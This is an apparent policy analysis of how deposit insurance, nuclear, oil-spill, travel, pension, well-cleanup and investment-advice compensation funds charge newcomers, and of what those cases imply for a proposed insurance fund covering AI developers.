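In 1838 New York passed a free-banking law, which let anyone who met its conditions open a bank without asking the legislature. Free banks paid nothing into the Safety Fund and it did not cover them, so they had an uncovered exemption. Instead, the law required them to deposit bonds or mortgages with the state as security for their notes. This security was imperfect because some of the bonds were issued by other American states and lost much of their value when several of those states defaulted in the early 1840s.

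Free banks' exemption from the Safety Fund hurt the fund, even though it never had to pay for a free bank's failure. Eleven members failed between 1840 and 1842, owing more than the fund held. The state borrowed to pay their creditors, and the surviving members repaid the debt out of later contributions. Hardly any new banks were joining to share that cost, and a member whose charter expired could reopen as a free bank. The fund dwindled and closed in 1866.

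Indiana controlled its banks much more tightly. Every insured bank was a branch of the State Bank of Indiana, whose directors inspected the branches twice a year and could order them to lend less. According to *Privatizing Deposit Insurance* (2007), published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, some people regard Indiana's plan as the best of those that preceded federal insurance.

Another eight states guaranteed deposits after the banking panic of 1907, beginning with Oklahoma in 1908. Oklahoma charged each new bank 3% of its capital on opening, then adjusted the payment after a year to match the bank's deposits. But deposits could grow a great deal in that year. In 1909 the fund had to deal with the failure of the Columbia Bank and Trust Company in Oklahoma City, whose deposits had multiplied in about twelve months.

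Sound banks could also avoid paying for weak ones. Kansas made membership voluntary, and an Oklahoma bank could leave the fund by switching to a federal charter. When farm prices collapsed after 1920, banks in these states failed in large numbers, and by 1930 none of the eight funds was still operating. Guaranteed deposits had made it easier for weak new banks to attract money, but falling farm prices would have strained any fund confined to a single farming state. This makes it hard to say how much the entry rules contributed to the funds' collapse.

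### Ten years of free cover

The United States ran something close to an experiment in free entry between 1996 and 2006. Its federal funds had a target reserve ratio of 1.25%, or $1.25 for every $100 of insured deposits. A law of 1991 required the FDIC to rebuild a fund that fell below the target. If it could not do so within a year, it had to charge every bank at least 23 basis points, or 23 cents for every $100 of deposits. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

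The fund for banks passed its target in 1995 and the one for savings institutions in 1996. Congress then prohibited the FDIC from charging well-capitalized banks with good ratings while a fund stayed above the 1.25% target. The FDIC's *Keeping the Promise* (2001) reports that 92% of the industry was paying nothing at the end of 2000, and that more than 900 banks had opened within the previous five years and never paid a premium. The FDIC's chairman, Donna Tanoue, told Congress that these new banks made up about a tenth of all insured institutions (House Financial Services Committee, *Deposit Insurance Reform*, 2001).

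Established banks were also getting free cover by then, but they had paid heavily to refill the funds in the early 1990s. According to the FDIC's *Options Paper August 2000* (2000), 844 new institutions held more than $44 billion of insured deposits by March 2000, and other members had supplied the $550 million needed to keep a 1.25% reserve against those deposits.

Existing banks that grew quickly could also benefit in this way. The FDIC compared two banks over the four years to the end of 1999. One increased its insured deposits from $19 million to $1.2 billion without buying another bank, while the other's fell from $763 million to $423 million. The shrinking bank had paid considerably more in premiums during the 1990s, although the growing bank was almost three times as large by the end.

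The exemption also depended on ratings that fairly described a bank's current condition but could change quickly, so a good rating was a poor reason to treat a bank's insurance as costless. Tanoue told the committee that almost 47% of the institutions that failed in the previous crisis had held one of the two best ratings two years before they failed, and more than 60% had held one three years before.

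### How the brokers moved their customers' cash

The largest inflow of free exposure came from established firms. In February 2000 the brokerage Merrill Lynch announced that it would offer federally insured accounts to many of its customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Challenges Banks With Account*. Merrill already moved its customers' spare cash automatically into money-market funds, which pay interest but carry no federal insurance. Investment Executive's *Merrill Lynch making a move* reported that this cash came to about $118 billion. Merrill planned to send much of it to two banks it owned. Because the $100,000 insurance limit applied separately at each bank, a customer could insure up to $200,000.

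American Banker reported in *Merrill's Sweeps Give FDIC $19B Headache* (2000) that Merrill moved $19 billion in the first half of 2000. Merrill paid no premium on this money. By the following spring the total was nearly $60 billion. Salomon Smith Barney, a brokerage owned by Citigroup, began a similar programme in January 2001 and moved $17 billion in three months. It used six Citigroup banks, so each customer could have $600,000 of cover.

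As a rule of thumb, each extra $17 billion of deposits lowered the bank fund's reserve ratio by one basis point, according to American Banker's *Merrill, Solly Put $28B Into Insured Accounts*. American Banker's *Citi Merrill Swept Fewer Funds in 2Q* reports that the inflow then slowed, with Salomon adding only $5.9 billion in the second quarter and Merrill largely finished. Together the two firms had moved about $83 billion, enough to lower the ratio by almost five basis points. The ratio had stood at 1.35%, ten basis points above the level at which premiums could return for everyone, so the two firms had used up about half of the industry's margin.

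A rule aimed at recently founded companies would have missed all of this, because the brokers and their banks were well established even though the exposure they brought was new. An AI fund could have the same problem with a large technology group that starts selling a more dangerous kind of model. Charging for exposure as it grows deals with this without requiring the fund to decide who counts as new.

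### Did free entry cause losses?

There is strong evidence that free entry was unfair and diluted the funds, but only weak evidence that it caused losses. The new banks' $44 billion in deposits was about 1.4% of insured deposits in the two federal funds. Without it, the combined reserve ratio at the end of 2000 would have been about two basis points higher. James Chessen, chief economist of the American Bankers Association, said in 2001 that the brokers' deposits had diluted the fund but had not triggered premiums for the industry. He called the problem one of fairness.

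The reserve ratio later fell close to 1.25%. In *A Guide to Deposit Insurance Reform* (Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, 2003), Martin attributes the fall to several expensive bank failures, the money the FDIC set aside for failures it expected, and the brokers' movement of their customers' cash. The costliest failure he mentions, Superior Bank in 2001, cost the FDIC $500 million. Superior had opened in 1988, before the premium holiday, so the holiday did not cause its entry.

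New banks were nevertheless expensive to insure. The FDIC calculated from losses between 1985 and 1999 that a premium reflecting their risk would exceed 20 basis points a year for their first five years. On $44 billion of deposits, that comes to more than $88 million a year, but most new banks were paying nothing. This is an estimate of the subsidy, and actual losses could be far lower in a quiet decade and far higher in a crisis. Statistical studies of new banks' failures are a better guide to whether they were riskier than similar older banks.

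Soon after the holiday ended, the fund's balance fell from about $52 billion at the end of 2007 to almost $21 billion below zero at the end of 2009. The FDIC's 2001 proposal would have raised about $1.4 billion a year before any rebates. Over ten years that would have added about $14 billion, which would have helped but not kept the fund solvent. New banks would have paid only a small part of it, so their free entry cannot explain much of the shortfall.

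### The case that nobody was free-riding

Some economists thought the complaint was mistaken in principle. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Deposit Insurance Reform Options* (2000), by a group of independent banking experts, pointed out that since 1991 the banks themselves had been responsible for the fund's losses. A new bank paid nothing on entry, but it would have to help pay for any failure after it joined, in proportion to its deposits. On this view, the new bank carried its share of the risk from the start, and the money already in the fund only spread the cost of failures over time.

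This is a good answer to the claim that newcomers paid nothing for the future, but a weaker one on dilution, as the committee accepted. If new deposits pushed the fund's ratio below 1.25%, all members had to refill the fund in proportion to their deposits. The newcomers' 1.4% share of the missing $550 million would have been less than $8 million, and older banks would have paid the rest. The committee's solution was to let the ratio fall below 1.25% without making anyone top up the fund.

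That was reasonable for a fund backed by the federal government, but less so for an AI fund without a state guarantee. The committee's approach also has the usual weakness of post-event assessment, since a bank that joined in 1998 and failed in 2001 would have left its debts to the other banks without ever having paid into the fund.

In *FDIC Reform*, a paper for the Cato Institute, Kaufman (2002) made a related case for leaving the system alone. He co-chaired the Shadow Committee, so his paper and the committee's statement are not independent opinions. Kaufman argued that the 1991 law had in effect made deposit insurance privately funded, and that the threat of an immediate premium increase protected taxpayers. He warned that if Congress let the FDIC refill the fund more slowly, the fund would be more likely to fall below zero and stay there. He also doubted that regulators could price risk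 well, because a bank's risk depends partly on how promptly regulators act when it gets into trouble. American Banker's *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece on the same side, claimed that banks no longer received any significant public subsidy from deposit insurance.

Events partly supported this. Congress relaxed the rule and the fund's balance fell below zero, although the financial crisis was so severe that the old rule might not have prevented it. But taxpayers did not pay for the fund's losses. At the end of 2009 the FDIC collected three years of premiums in advance, about $46 billion, and the banks rebuilt the fund over the following years. This worked because thousands of solvent banks were left to pay. A fund with five large developers could not count on having enough solvent members left to do the same.

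The loudest critics of the free-riders also had something to gain. Kenneth Guenther, who led a trade group for small banks, called Merrill and Salomon "freeloaders". The small banks he represented competed with the brokers for deposits, and most of those banks were paying no premiums either. A Merrill spokesman replied that growth at large, well-run institutions posed no risk to the fund. An unnamed spokesman for another large institution accused small-bank lobbyists of raising false alarms. When the committee's chairman asked Tanoue whether charging fast-growing banks was a matter of risk or of fairness, she said that fast growth was not risky in itself.

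The complaint about dilution may be correct even though it is self-interested, but the self-interest is a reason for legislators to ask for the calculation behind it. Established AI developers could present a large entry fee as a matter of fairness when its main effect would be to keep a competitor out. A fund can test such a claim by comparing the proposed fee with the reserve that the newcomer's exposure requires. If the fee is well above that amount, the incumbents are asking for more than fairness requires.

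### Who owns the money in the fund

Much of the disagreement is over whether past premiums still belong to the banks that paid them. The FDIC's options paper set out two answers. The first is that premiums are a user fee, like car insurance premiums, which drivers do not get back if they have no accident. A new bank then owes a fair price for its own risk from the time it joins, but nothing to older banks for their past premiums. The second is that the fund is a mutual, whose members keep a claim on their contributions. A newcomer that shares the existing reserves without paying in is then taking something that belongs to others.

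An AI fund would need to decide who owns its reserves before it collects its first premium, because ownership determines whether an entry payment is fair. If developers own the reserves, a newcomer should buy a share of them, and a departing member has a case for a refund. If the public owns them, fairness requires only a risk-based premium, and only the fund's need to stay solvent could justify an extra payment on entry.

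American regulators considered several remedies in 2000. They could place a surcharge on new and fast-growing banks, charge every bank a modest annual fee, or keep a separate reserve for each bank, which would grow with that bank's deposits. The FDIC settled on charging all banks premiums regardless of the fund's size, with rebates when the fund grew too large. It wanted to base rebates on each bank's past payments. If they were based on current deposits, a bank could increase its rebate simply by growing, even though its growth would dilute the fund.

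The FDIC's 2001 report illustrates the effect with two banks in the safest group, which pays one basis point a year. The first, with $100 million in deposits, pays $10,000 and receives a rebate of $13,757, so it gains $3,757. The second has recently grown from $100 million to $1 billion in deposits. It pays $100,000 but receives the same rebate, because it made its past payments as a small bank, so its net cost is $86,243. The rebates take account of its larger payments only after five years, and it catches up fully by the tenth.

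A new bank would receive no rebate at first. The FDIC recognized that if rebates counted every premium a bank had ever paid, a newcomer would need decades to catch up with older competitors, so it suggested counting only premiums from a limited number of years.

Martin noticed a subtler fault in basing rebates on past payments. Risky banks pay higher premiums, so they would get more back, which weakens their reason to be careful. He preferred to base rebates on the amount of deposits a bank had insured in the past, so that two banks of the same size would get the same rebate, however risky they had been.

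### The reform of 2005

Congress passed the reform in the Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005, which became law in February 2006. It merged the two funds and allowed the FDIC to charge every bank according to its risk, regardless of how much money the fund held. Banks that had refilled the funds in the early 1990s received a one-time credit towards future premiums.

The credits totaled about $4.7 billion, and Congress divided them in proportion to the deposits on which banks paid premiums at the end of 1996, which was close to Martin's approach. Charges resumed in 2007, at five to seven basis points for the safest group. Older banks could pay largely with credits, while banks founded after 1996 had to pay cash. At those rates, a new bank with $100 million of deposits owed $50,000 to $70,000 a year.

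*Modifying Federal Deposit Insurance* (2005), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), had warned that under this compromise the fund would collect a dollar less in cash for every dollar of credit. If a bank that was paying with credits failed, the surviving banks would have to cover its losses. By then about 1,000 institutions chartered since 1996 had never paid, which credits would partly correct. The CBO observed that credits could help steady premiums if banks could use them only in years of heavy losses. Congress did not impose that limit, and banks used much of their credit in 2007 and 2008, shortly before the fund ran out of money.

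An AI fund that wants to reward its founding members could follow the CBO's suggestion and give them credits that they may use only against a special charge after a disaster. The fund would then collect full premiums from everyone in ordinary years, and founders would still pay less than latecomers when it levied a special charge.

### Higher rates for new banks

The FDIC had trouble pricing insurance for new banks even with decades of records. For its 2001 report, it built a model that scored banks' risk using supervisors' ratings, capital, profits, bad loans and other figures. It left out banks less than five years old because their finances looked so different from those of established banks. The report's worked example put well-rated new banks in a group that paid six basis points, compared with one basis point for the safest older banks.

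Six basis points was well below the 20 or more that past losses implied. The FDIC explained that it did not want to discourage new banks unduly. At that rate, the 844 newcomers would have paid about $26 million a year, at least $62 million less than their expected cost. The discount came to about $1.50 a year for every $100,000 of deposits on which American banks would pay premiums. It was this small because new banks held a small share of those deposits. If a new AI developer joined five others and brought as much risk as each of them, the same proportional discount would be a noticeable part of everyone's bill.

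The FDIC also capped the rates for the worst banks. It calculated that the expected cost of insuring the weakest group was almost 97 basis points a year, but in its example it charged them 40, because a higher premium might cause the failures it was meant to pay for. Less risky banks had to make up the difference. A new developer with little cash could make the same argument for a cap, and the fund would again have to disclose who was paying for it.

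American rules treat a bank as new for its first five years. Since 2023, a small new bank in the lowest-risk category has paid a base rate of nine basis points. Well-rated established banks of similar size pay between five and 18 basis points, depending on their finances, so the new bank pays more than the safest of them but less than some of the weaker ones. This is a sensible way to treat a member about which little is known, because the charge starts at a cautious standard rate and can fall later if the bank builds a good record.

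### The credit unions' deposit

American credit unions, which are cooperatives owned by their savers, deal with dilution more simply. Under a 1984 law, each insured credit union keeps a deposit in the national insurance fund equal to 1% of its insured savings. A new credit union with $10 million in savings puts in $100,000. If its savings grow to $50 million, it adds $400,000, and if they shrink, it gets money back. The deposit remains an asset of the credit union, which can recover the money if it leaves the fund.

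Newcomers and fast growers therefore pay for the reserves their own exposure requires, and nobody has to decide which institutions count as new or fast-growing. The FDIC's proposal to keep a separate reserve for each bank would have worked in much the same way. In the version American Banker described, a bank with $100 million in deposits would have kept $1.25 million in the fund.

The deposit protects the fund only partly, because the fund also holds reserves beyond the 1%, which new savings still dilute. The deposit also doesn't charge for risk, since a reckless credit union deposits the same share as a careful one. The fund can use the deposits to pay for losses, and members must then replace the money. In 2009, losses at several large institutions that served other credit unions would have used up a large part of the deposits, and Congress created a temporary fund so that credit unions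 could spread the cost over several years.

Like an entry payment, a deposit protects the reserve ratio but does not cover expected losses, so an AI fund would still need a risk-based premium. But a developer that later left the business safely could get its deposit back, which makes a deposit easier to justify than a large entry fee that incumbents keep.

### Europe's rules for new and small banks

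The European Union has national funds that protect depositors and a common fund for the banking union, which consists mostly of countries that use the euro. A 2014 directive required the national funds to reach 0.8% of covered deposits by July 2024. They charge each bank according to its deposits and risk. The common fund, the Single Resolution Fund, pays for winding up or restructuring failing banks and has a target of at least 1% of covered deposits.

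A 2015 regulation governs banks' contributions to resolution funds. A bank that comes under supervision partway through the year pays for the full months that remain, so one that joins on 1 October owes a quarter of its annual charge. It owes no entry payment for the reserves already in the fund. Small banks pay a lump sum instead of a charge based on many risk indicators. A bank with total assets under €1 billion qualifies if its liabilities, excluding its own capital and covered deposits, are no more than €300 million. The lump sum ranges from €1,000 for the smallest banks to €50,000.

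The lump sum spares small banks paperwork more than it excuses them from paying for the risk they pose. If a bank of that size fails, the authorities will normally close it through ordinary insolvency, without using the resolution fund, so its expected cost to the fund is small. An AI fund could copy the lump sum for developers whose models could do only limited damage, but it should not copy the size test, which works only because a small bank cannot leave a very large debt.

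Europe may also be repeating the American premium holiday. The Single Resolution Fund reached its target at the end of 2023, and in 2024 the board that manages it collected no regular annual contributions. If that continues for a decade, new banks will again have the protection of reserves they did not help build.

The latest survey by the International Association of Deposit Insurers found that most deposit insurers now charge different premiums to different banks, but this is weak evidence that their prices match risk. The United States formally had risk-based premiums throughout its premium holiday, with rates of up to 27 basis points, yet more than nine banks in ten paid a rate of zero.

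### Where the comparison with AI fails

All of these remedies depend on counting insured deposits, and AI developers have no equivalent. Insured deposits also limit the insurer's loss, since a bank with $50 million of them cannot cost the insurer much more than that. An AI fund could require a 1% deposit, but it would first have to decide 1% of what, and two reasonable estimates of the harm a model could do might differ by a factor of a hundred.

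Regulators also supervise banks closely, both before they take their first deposit and for as long as they stay open. In the United States, examiners inspect banks regularly, regulators set minimum capital, and the law lets the authorities close a bank whose capital falls below 2% of its assets. When a bank fails, the insurer usually recovers part of its outlay by selling the bank's assets. Where supervision was poor, insurance did badly even though deposits could be counted. The FDIC names weak supervision as a major factor in the collapse of private insurance funds in Ohio and Maryland in 1985 and in Rhode Island in 1991. An AI fund that began before there were capable inspectors would be more like those funds than like the FDIC.

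The clearest difference is that every member of an AI fund would be new for the purpose of setting a premium. A bank that opened in 2000 had no record with the FDIC, but it took deposits and made loans as thousands of banks had done before, and the agency knew roughly how often young banks failed. Even so, the FDIC did not trust its model to score banks in their first five years. Because there are no catastrophic losses on record for frontier AI, the oldest developer is as hard to price as the newest.

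## How other guarantee and compensation funds treat newcomers

Funds that pay for nuclear accidents, oil spills and abandoned oil wells resemble an AI fund more closely than deposit insurance does, because these harms fall mostly on people who never chose the company responsible. Some of these funds exempt small companies, while others require a bond or a fee from newcomers. Several of the largest recorded losses in such schemes have come from companies that were decades old.

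### Small nuclear reactors

The Price-Anderson Act has provided a compensation system for nuclear accidents in the United States since 1957. The first layer is private insurance, and plant owners buy $500 million of cover for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. That is about 0.22% of the cover, compared with the 6% to 10% that Trout thinks insurers might charge an AI developer.

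The second layer is collected after an accident. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every large reactor in the country owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million each. With 95 reactors in the pool, the maximum total is about $15 billion. After a $5 billion accident, insurers would pay the first $500 million and each reactor would owe about $47 million. If a court found that the damage might exceed both layers, each reactor could owe another $7.9 million. Congress would have to decide what to do about any remaining damage, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the act does not specify where the money would come from.

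Owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, which limits the pool's income to about $2.3 billion a year. Collecting $15 billion would take more than six years. The limit protects owners from a sudden demand they could not meet, but victims might have to wait unless someone lent the pool the money.

The operator of a new large reactor pays no entry fee and owes the same share as the operator of a forty-year-old one. Each new large reactor adds $158 million to what the pool can raise. The share does not depend on risk, so an inexperienced operator owes as much per reactor as the best one in the industry.

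The best-known American nuclear accident involved a newcomer. The reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in March 1979 had entered commercial service only three months earlier. Insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so other reactor owners paid nothing. No American nuclear accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance, so nobody has tested whether owners would pay their assessments. They might have trouble paying if the accident also closed their own plants. Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012, fourteen months after the Fukushima accident.

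Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses the nuclear system as a model for AI, partly because operators watch one another closely. Members of the mutual that insures their property must join an industry institute that inspects plants. The institute once got two senior executives dismissed by telling their company's board and the NRC about warnings the executives had ignored. A newcomer to such a system is scrutinized by experienced operators and also helps pay for their accidents.

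Smaller reactors have much easier terms. According to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, the $500 million insurance requirement and the second layer apply only to reactors with more than 100 megawatts of electrical capacity. Owners of smaller reactors need at most $74 million of insurance and never pay for anyone else's accident. The federal government indemnifies them for up to $500 million above their insurance. This is a covered exemption, but taxpayers bear the cost instead of the owners of other reactors.

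The government charges very little for this indemnity. Its standard fee is $30 a year per megawatt of heat output, so a reactor that produces 250 megawatts of heat (enough for roughly 80 megawatts of electricity) would pay $7,500 a year. That covers the government's expected cost only if the yearly chance of a $500 million claim is below about 1 in 67,000, which it may well be.

The exemption mattered little when most small reactors were for research or demonstration. It matters more now that companies plan to sell small modular reactors, which they would build largely in factories and install in groups. Supporters of lighter treatment can point out that a small reactor contains less radioactive fuel and earns less money. A $158 million assessment is $158 per kilowatt of capacity for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, but almost $2,000 per kilowatt for an 80-megawatt one.

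The case against exempting small reactors is that one site can hold several of them. Six 80-megawatt modules would have almost half the capacity of a large reactor, and a single earthquake could damage all six. If regulators counted each module separately, the owner would pay nothing into the pool. In 2005 Congress addressed a related problem by letting owners count several modules of 100 to 300 megawatts each as one reactor, up to a combined 1,300 megawatts. Those owners avoid a separate assessment for each module, but the rule does not cover groups of modules that are each below 100 megawatts.

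Victims of an accident at a small reactor could also receive much less. The government's $500 million limit dates from 1957, whereas regulators adjust the large reactors' assessments for inflation every five years. The two layers for large reactors now provide about $16 billion, almost thirty times as much as a small reactor's insurance and indemnity together. An accident at a small reactor would probably cause less damage, but nobody has shown that it would cause only one-thirtieth as much.

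An AI fund that exempted models below a compute threshold could face the same problem if a developer trained several models just under the limit. The fund could count a developer's models together, as Congress did with larger modules, but it would then need to charge for the total.

### Small importers of oil

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay for spills from tankers. A shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. The main fund then pays until total compensation for the spill reaches 203 million special drawing rights (an IMF unit of account), or roughly $275 million.

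Companies that receive oil by sea finance the main oil spill compensation fund. Under the 1992 treaty that created it, a company pays if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil in a year. Smaller importers pay nothing, but the fund still covers spills from tankers bringing them oil.

Exempting small importers while still covering them costs the other importers very little. If the fund needs $30 million and companies above the threshold receive 1.5 billion tonnes between them, the charge is two cents a tonne, and an importer just below the threshold avoids paying about $3,000. An importer just above it pays for all of its oil, but a $3,000 charge gives it little reason to turn away a shipment. The treaty also counts companies under common control together, so a large importer can't avoid the charge by splitting itself up.

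The exemption is safe because a tonne of oil poses much the same risk whoever receives it. A levy on AI revenue would lack this advantage because the risk per dollar of revenue differs between developers.

After a major spill, the treaty's fund charges importers in countries that were members on the day of the spill, based on how much oil they received in the previous calendar year. Importers in countries that join later owe nothing for that spill, and neither do companies that had not yet started importing. An AI fund that used post-event assessments could copy this rule, so that a new laboratory would not have to pay for a disaster that happened before it existed.

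A supplementary fund, operating since 2005, raises the compensation limit to 750 million special drawing rights for countries that join it. It treats every member country as receiving at least one million tonnes of oil a year, and the government pays for any shortfall. The smallest members therefore make a minimum contribution, which would be $20,000 at two cents a tonne.

The funds' worst shortfall was caused by the limit on payments per spill, not by exempt importers. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, about €171.5 million was available for claims many times larger, and the fund at first paid only 15% of each approved claim. The supplementary fund was partly a response to this shortfall.

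Governments tell the funds who has received oil, and some have reported years late. The funds now withhold payments to a country's public authorities if its reports are two or more years overdue, although other victims can still collect. A fund that relied on AI developers to report their own training compute would need a similar penalty, ideally one that also let victims collect.

### New travel companies

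In Britain, a company that sells package holidays with flights needs a licence from the Civil Aviation Authority. If the company fails, a shared fund refunds customers who have not yet travelled and brings home those who are abroad. Until 2008 each licence holder had to post a bond, usually from a bank or insurer. Most now pay a flat charge of £2.50 per passenger instead, but the authority has continued to require bonds from new licence holders.

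The bond makes up for a newcomer's lack of contributions. Suppose a new company posts a £500,000 bond and fails owing customers £5 million. The bond pays the first tenth and the fund pays the rest. At £2.50 per passenger, the company would have had to carry 200,000 people to contribute the same amount through the levy. The bond's issuer also has a reason to check the company's accounts before issuing it.

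The fund's largest loss came from Thomas Cook, one of the oldest companies in the business. Founded in 1841, it collapsed in September 2019 with about 150,000 customers abroad and cost the fund several hundred million pounds. XL Leisure Group had failed in September 2008, only months after most companies stopped posting bonds. The flat charge was £1 at the time and rose to £2.50 the following year.

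These failures show that an established company can become a greater danger than a newcomer. Bonds for newcomers are still useful, because they pay for small failures that attract less attention. The British authority can also demand security from an older company whose finances worry it. An AI fund would need the same power, and would need to consider what a developer's models could do as well as its accounts.

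### New pension promises

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a US government agency, pays pensions when a company fails and its pension plan is short of money. It phases in its guarantee of new promises over five years. If a company increased pensions less than five years before its plan ended, the agency guarantees 20% of the increase, or $20 a month if that is more, for each full year between the increase and the plan's end.

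For example, if a company raised a worker's pension by $200 a month and its plan ended two years later, the agency would guarantee $80 of the increase. If the increase was only $30 a month, the agency would guarantee all of it, because two years at $20 comes to $40. The guarantee for a new plan's benefits phases in the same way.

The rule limits moral hazard. Without it, managers and workers at a failing company could agree on lower wages and much higher pensions, knowing that other companies' premiums would pay for the pensions. Because the limit applies to recent promises instead of recent members, even a century-old company cannot get full cover for a promise it made last year. An AI fund could apply this idea to a developer's latest model, which has no safety record even if the developer has existed for a decade.

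Newcomers still pay premiums while their cover is incomplete. In 2025 a company paid $106 per plan member, plus $52 for every $1,000 of shortfall in the plan's funding, with this second charge capped at $717 per member. Employers with 25 or fewer workers had a lower cap, which worked out at $100 per member for a plan with 20 members. The lower cap partly exempts small employers from the risk-based charge, but the agency still covers their plans.

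The phase-in has not prevented very large claims, because most pension promises were far more than five years old. United Airlines' plans cost the agency more than $7 billion in 2005, a few years after the agency took on Bethlehem Steel's pensions. The agency's fund for single employers went from a deficit of more than $20 billion in the mid-2000s to a surplus of about $54 billion by 2024, after Congress raised premiums and financial conditions improved. The phase-in can explain only a small part of that change.

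Limited cover also leaves workers with part of the loss, though they may know that a recent increase is not fully guaranteed. Victims of an AI disaster would have had no such warning, so an AI fund could pay them in full and recover the unguaranteed part from security the developer had posted in advance.

### New owners of old wells

The Canadian province of Alberta charges new oil and gas companies an entry fee. Companies must seal their wells and restore the land when production ends. If a company goes bankrupt first, the industry-funded Orphan Well Association does the work. A company pays C$10,000 when it gets its first licence, then an annual levy in proportion to its estimated share of the industry's cleanup costs.

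The levy raised C$135 million in 2024–25, so a company responsible for 0.1% of the estimated costs would have owed C$135,000. The entry fee is small by comparison and often would not cover the cost of cleaning up even one well. It is too small to restore a reserve ratio, and it is the same no matter how many wells the newcomer has bought.

That omission matters because a new company can acquire many old wells quickly. In 2016 Perpetual Energy, an established producer, sold a subsidiary with ageing gas wells for a nominal sum. Under its new owners, the subsidiary became Sequoia Resources, which went bankrupt in 2018 and left more than 2,000 wells. Sequoia's bankruptcy trustee sued Perpetual over the sale, and the litigation lasted years.

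Another producer, Redwater Energy, received its first licences in 2009 and was insolvent by 2015. More than half of its 127 wells, pipelines and other facilities were inactive or exhausted. Its bankruptcy trustee wanted to sell the productive ones to repay lenders and leave the rest to the association. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the sale proceeds had to go towards cleanup first. The ruling protected the association far better than the entry fee had, because it stopped lenders from taking assets that could pay for part of the cleanup.

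The number of orphan wells rose from about 700 in 2015 to more than 3,000 by 2019. Low oil and gas prices were a major cause. Governments had to lend the association hundreds of millions of dollars. The regulator now examines companies' finances more closely and can require security when wells change hands.

An AI developer could sell a dangerous model to a newcomer with little capital, as Perpetual did with its wells. An entry payment would protect the fund only if it reflected the risk of the models the newcomer acquired, and the seller might need to remain liable for a time. Models pose a further problem because a developer, unlike the owner of a well, can sell one copy and keep another.

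### Insurers that join after a failure

American insurance guaranty associations, the model for Friedman's plan, mostly collect money after an insurer fails. Every state has them, and an insurer generally must join to sell the kinds of policy they cover. The associations pay claims up to a limit, often $300,000, and charge the remaining insurers in proportion to their premiums in the state. Most states cap the annual charge at about 2% of an insurer's premiums.

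Property and life insurance funds usually treat newcomers differently. A property insurer normally pays in proportion to its premiums in the year before the assessment. Suppose a fund needs another $100 million in 2026 for an insurer that failed in 2023, and property insurers collected $10 billion of premiums in the state in 2025. Each owes 1% of its 2025 premiums, so an insurer that opened in 2024 and collected $50 million in 2025 owes $500,000. A life insurer's share normally depends on its premiums in the three years before the failure, so one that opened afterwards pays nothing for that failure.

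The life insurance rule is fairer to newcomers, but it leaves fewer companies to pay. Losing some payers is a minor problem with hundreds of insurers but a serious one with half a dozen AI developers. The property insurance rule would let the fund charge later entrants too, but a large enough bill could deter companies from entering.

Under either rule, a new insurer that fails before any other insurer does will have contributed nothing. States deal with this mainly by requiring minimum capital before an insurer opens. Many also make insurers from other states operate for several years before they can apply for a licence.

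The associations have kept paying claims through some very large failures, but the companies that seemed most responsible have not always borne the cost. Penn Treaty, which sold insurance covering nursing-home stays and other long-term care, went into liquidation in 2017. Health insurers had to pay much of the cost, although many had never sold such policies. State regulators later changed their model law so that life insurers would share the cost of similar failures. Many states also let insurers deduct assessments from their taxes over several years, so the public pays part of the cost.

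### Britain's failed investment advisers

The strongest evidence against exempting small companies comes from British investment advice. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays customers of failed financial firms, up to £85,000 each for bad investment advice, and charges the surviving firms. Between 2016 and 2022, customers of advice firms received £973 million in compensation. The scheme paid £757 million of this because the firms responsible had left the market, according to *Capital deduction for redress* (2023), a consultation paper from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the advisers.

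In a market of about 5,000 firms, 75 caused 95% of the scheme's costs, an average of £9.6 million each. Advice firms must hold at least £20,000 of capital, or 5% to 10% of their annual investment income if that is more. The average cost per firm was therefore almost 480 times the £20,000 minimum. Firms must also carry insurance, but it evidently left a great deal unpaid.

The FCA classed 4,915 of the 4,939 firms covered by its proposal as small. Exempting small firms under that definition would have excused almost every adviser from the levy, very probably including most firms like the 75. A narrower exemption would do less damage, but only if it could separate the few dangerous firms from the thousands of harmless ones.

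A firm's complaint record helps predict whether it will receive more complaints. Among firms with no complaints for six years, 6% received a complaint about investments in the following two years, compared with 37% of firms that already had at least one. For pension advice, the figures were 8% and 45%. But about 288 new firms enter the market each year, and they have no complaints simply because they haven't had time to receive any. A levy based on complaints would put a reckless newcomer in the same group as an adviser with a clean record of many years.

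The figures for the 75 firms measure how concentrated losses are, so they do not prove that new advisers are especially dangerous. Bad pension advice can take years to come to light, and by then the firm that gave it may no longer be new.

Newcomers may also subsidize older firms. FCA rules let the scheme base a levy on the compensation it expects to pay over the next year, or on a third of what it expects to pay over three years if that is higher. It therefore collects much of its money long after firms gave the bad advice that led to the claims. An adviser who opened in 2025 could pay in 2026 for advice that a failed competitor gave in 2016.

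Firms that leave have a much lighter burden. Under the FCA's *FEES 6.7 Payment of levies*, a departing firm must pay the levies it already owes. The scheme can charge it for further costs from its final year only until it loses its authorization. An AI fund with the same rule could lose its claim on a developer before anyone discovered the harm the developer's models had done.

In November 2023 the FCA proposed that advice firms set money aside as soon as they became aware of likely claims. A firm would multiply the number of customers affected by the average compensation and by the probability of having to pay, normally at least 28%. For example, with 40 complaints, average compensation of £11,273 and a 28% probability of paying, it would set aside about £126,000, less anything its insurer would cover. If that left the firm with too little capital, it could not pay dividends until it made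 up the shortfall. About 500 sole traders and unlimited partnerships would have been exempt from the dividend restriction.

The proposal targeted the firms likely to cause losses. The FCA had considered raising the minimum capital for everyone, but decided this would penalize harmless firms without giving dangerous ones a reason to improve. It estimated the proposal's ongoing cost at about £1,000 a year for a small firm. The whole industry would have spent about £5.5 million a year, and the plan would have had to cut the scheme's costs by 5.6% to break even.

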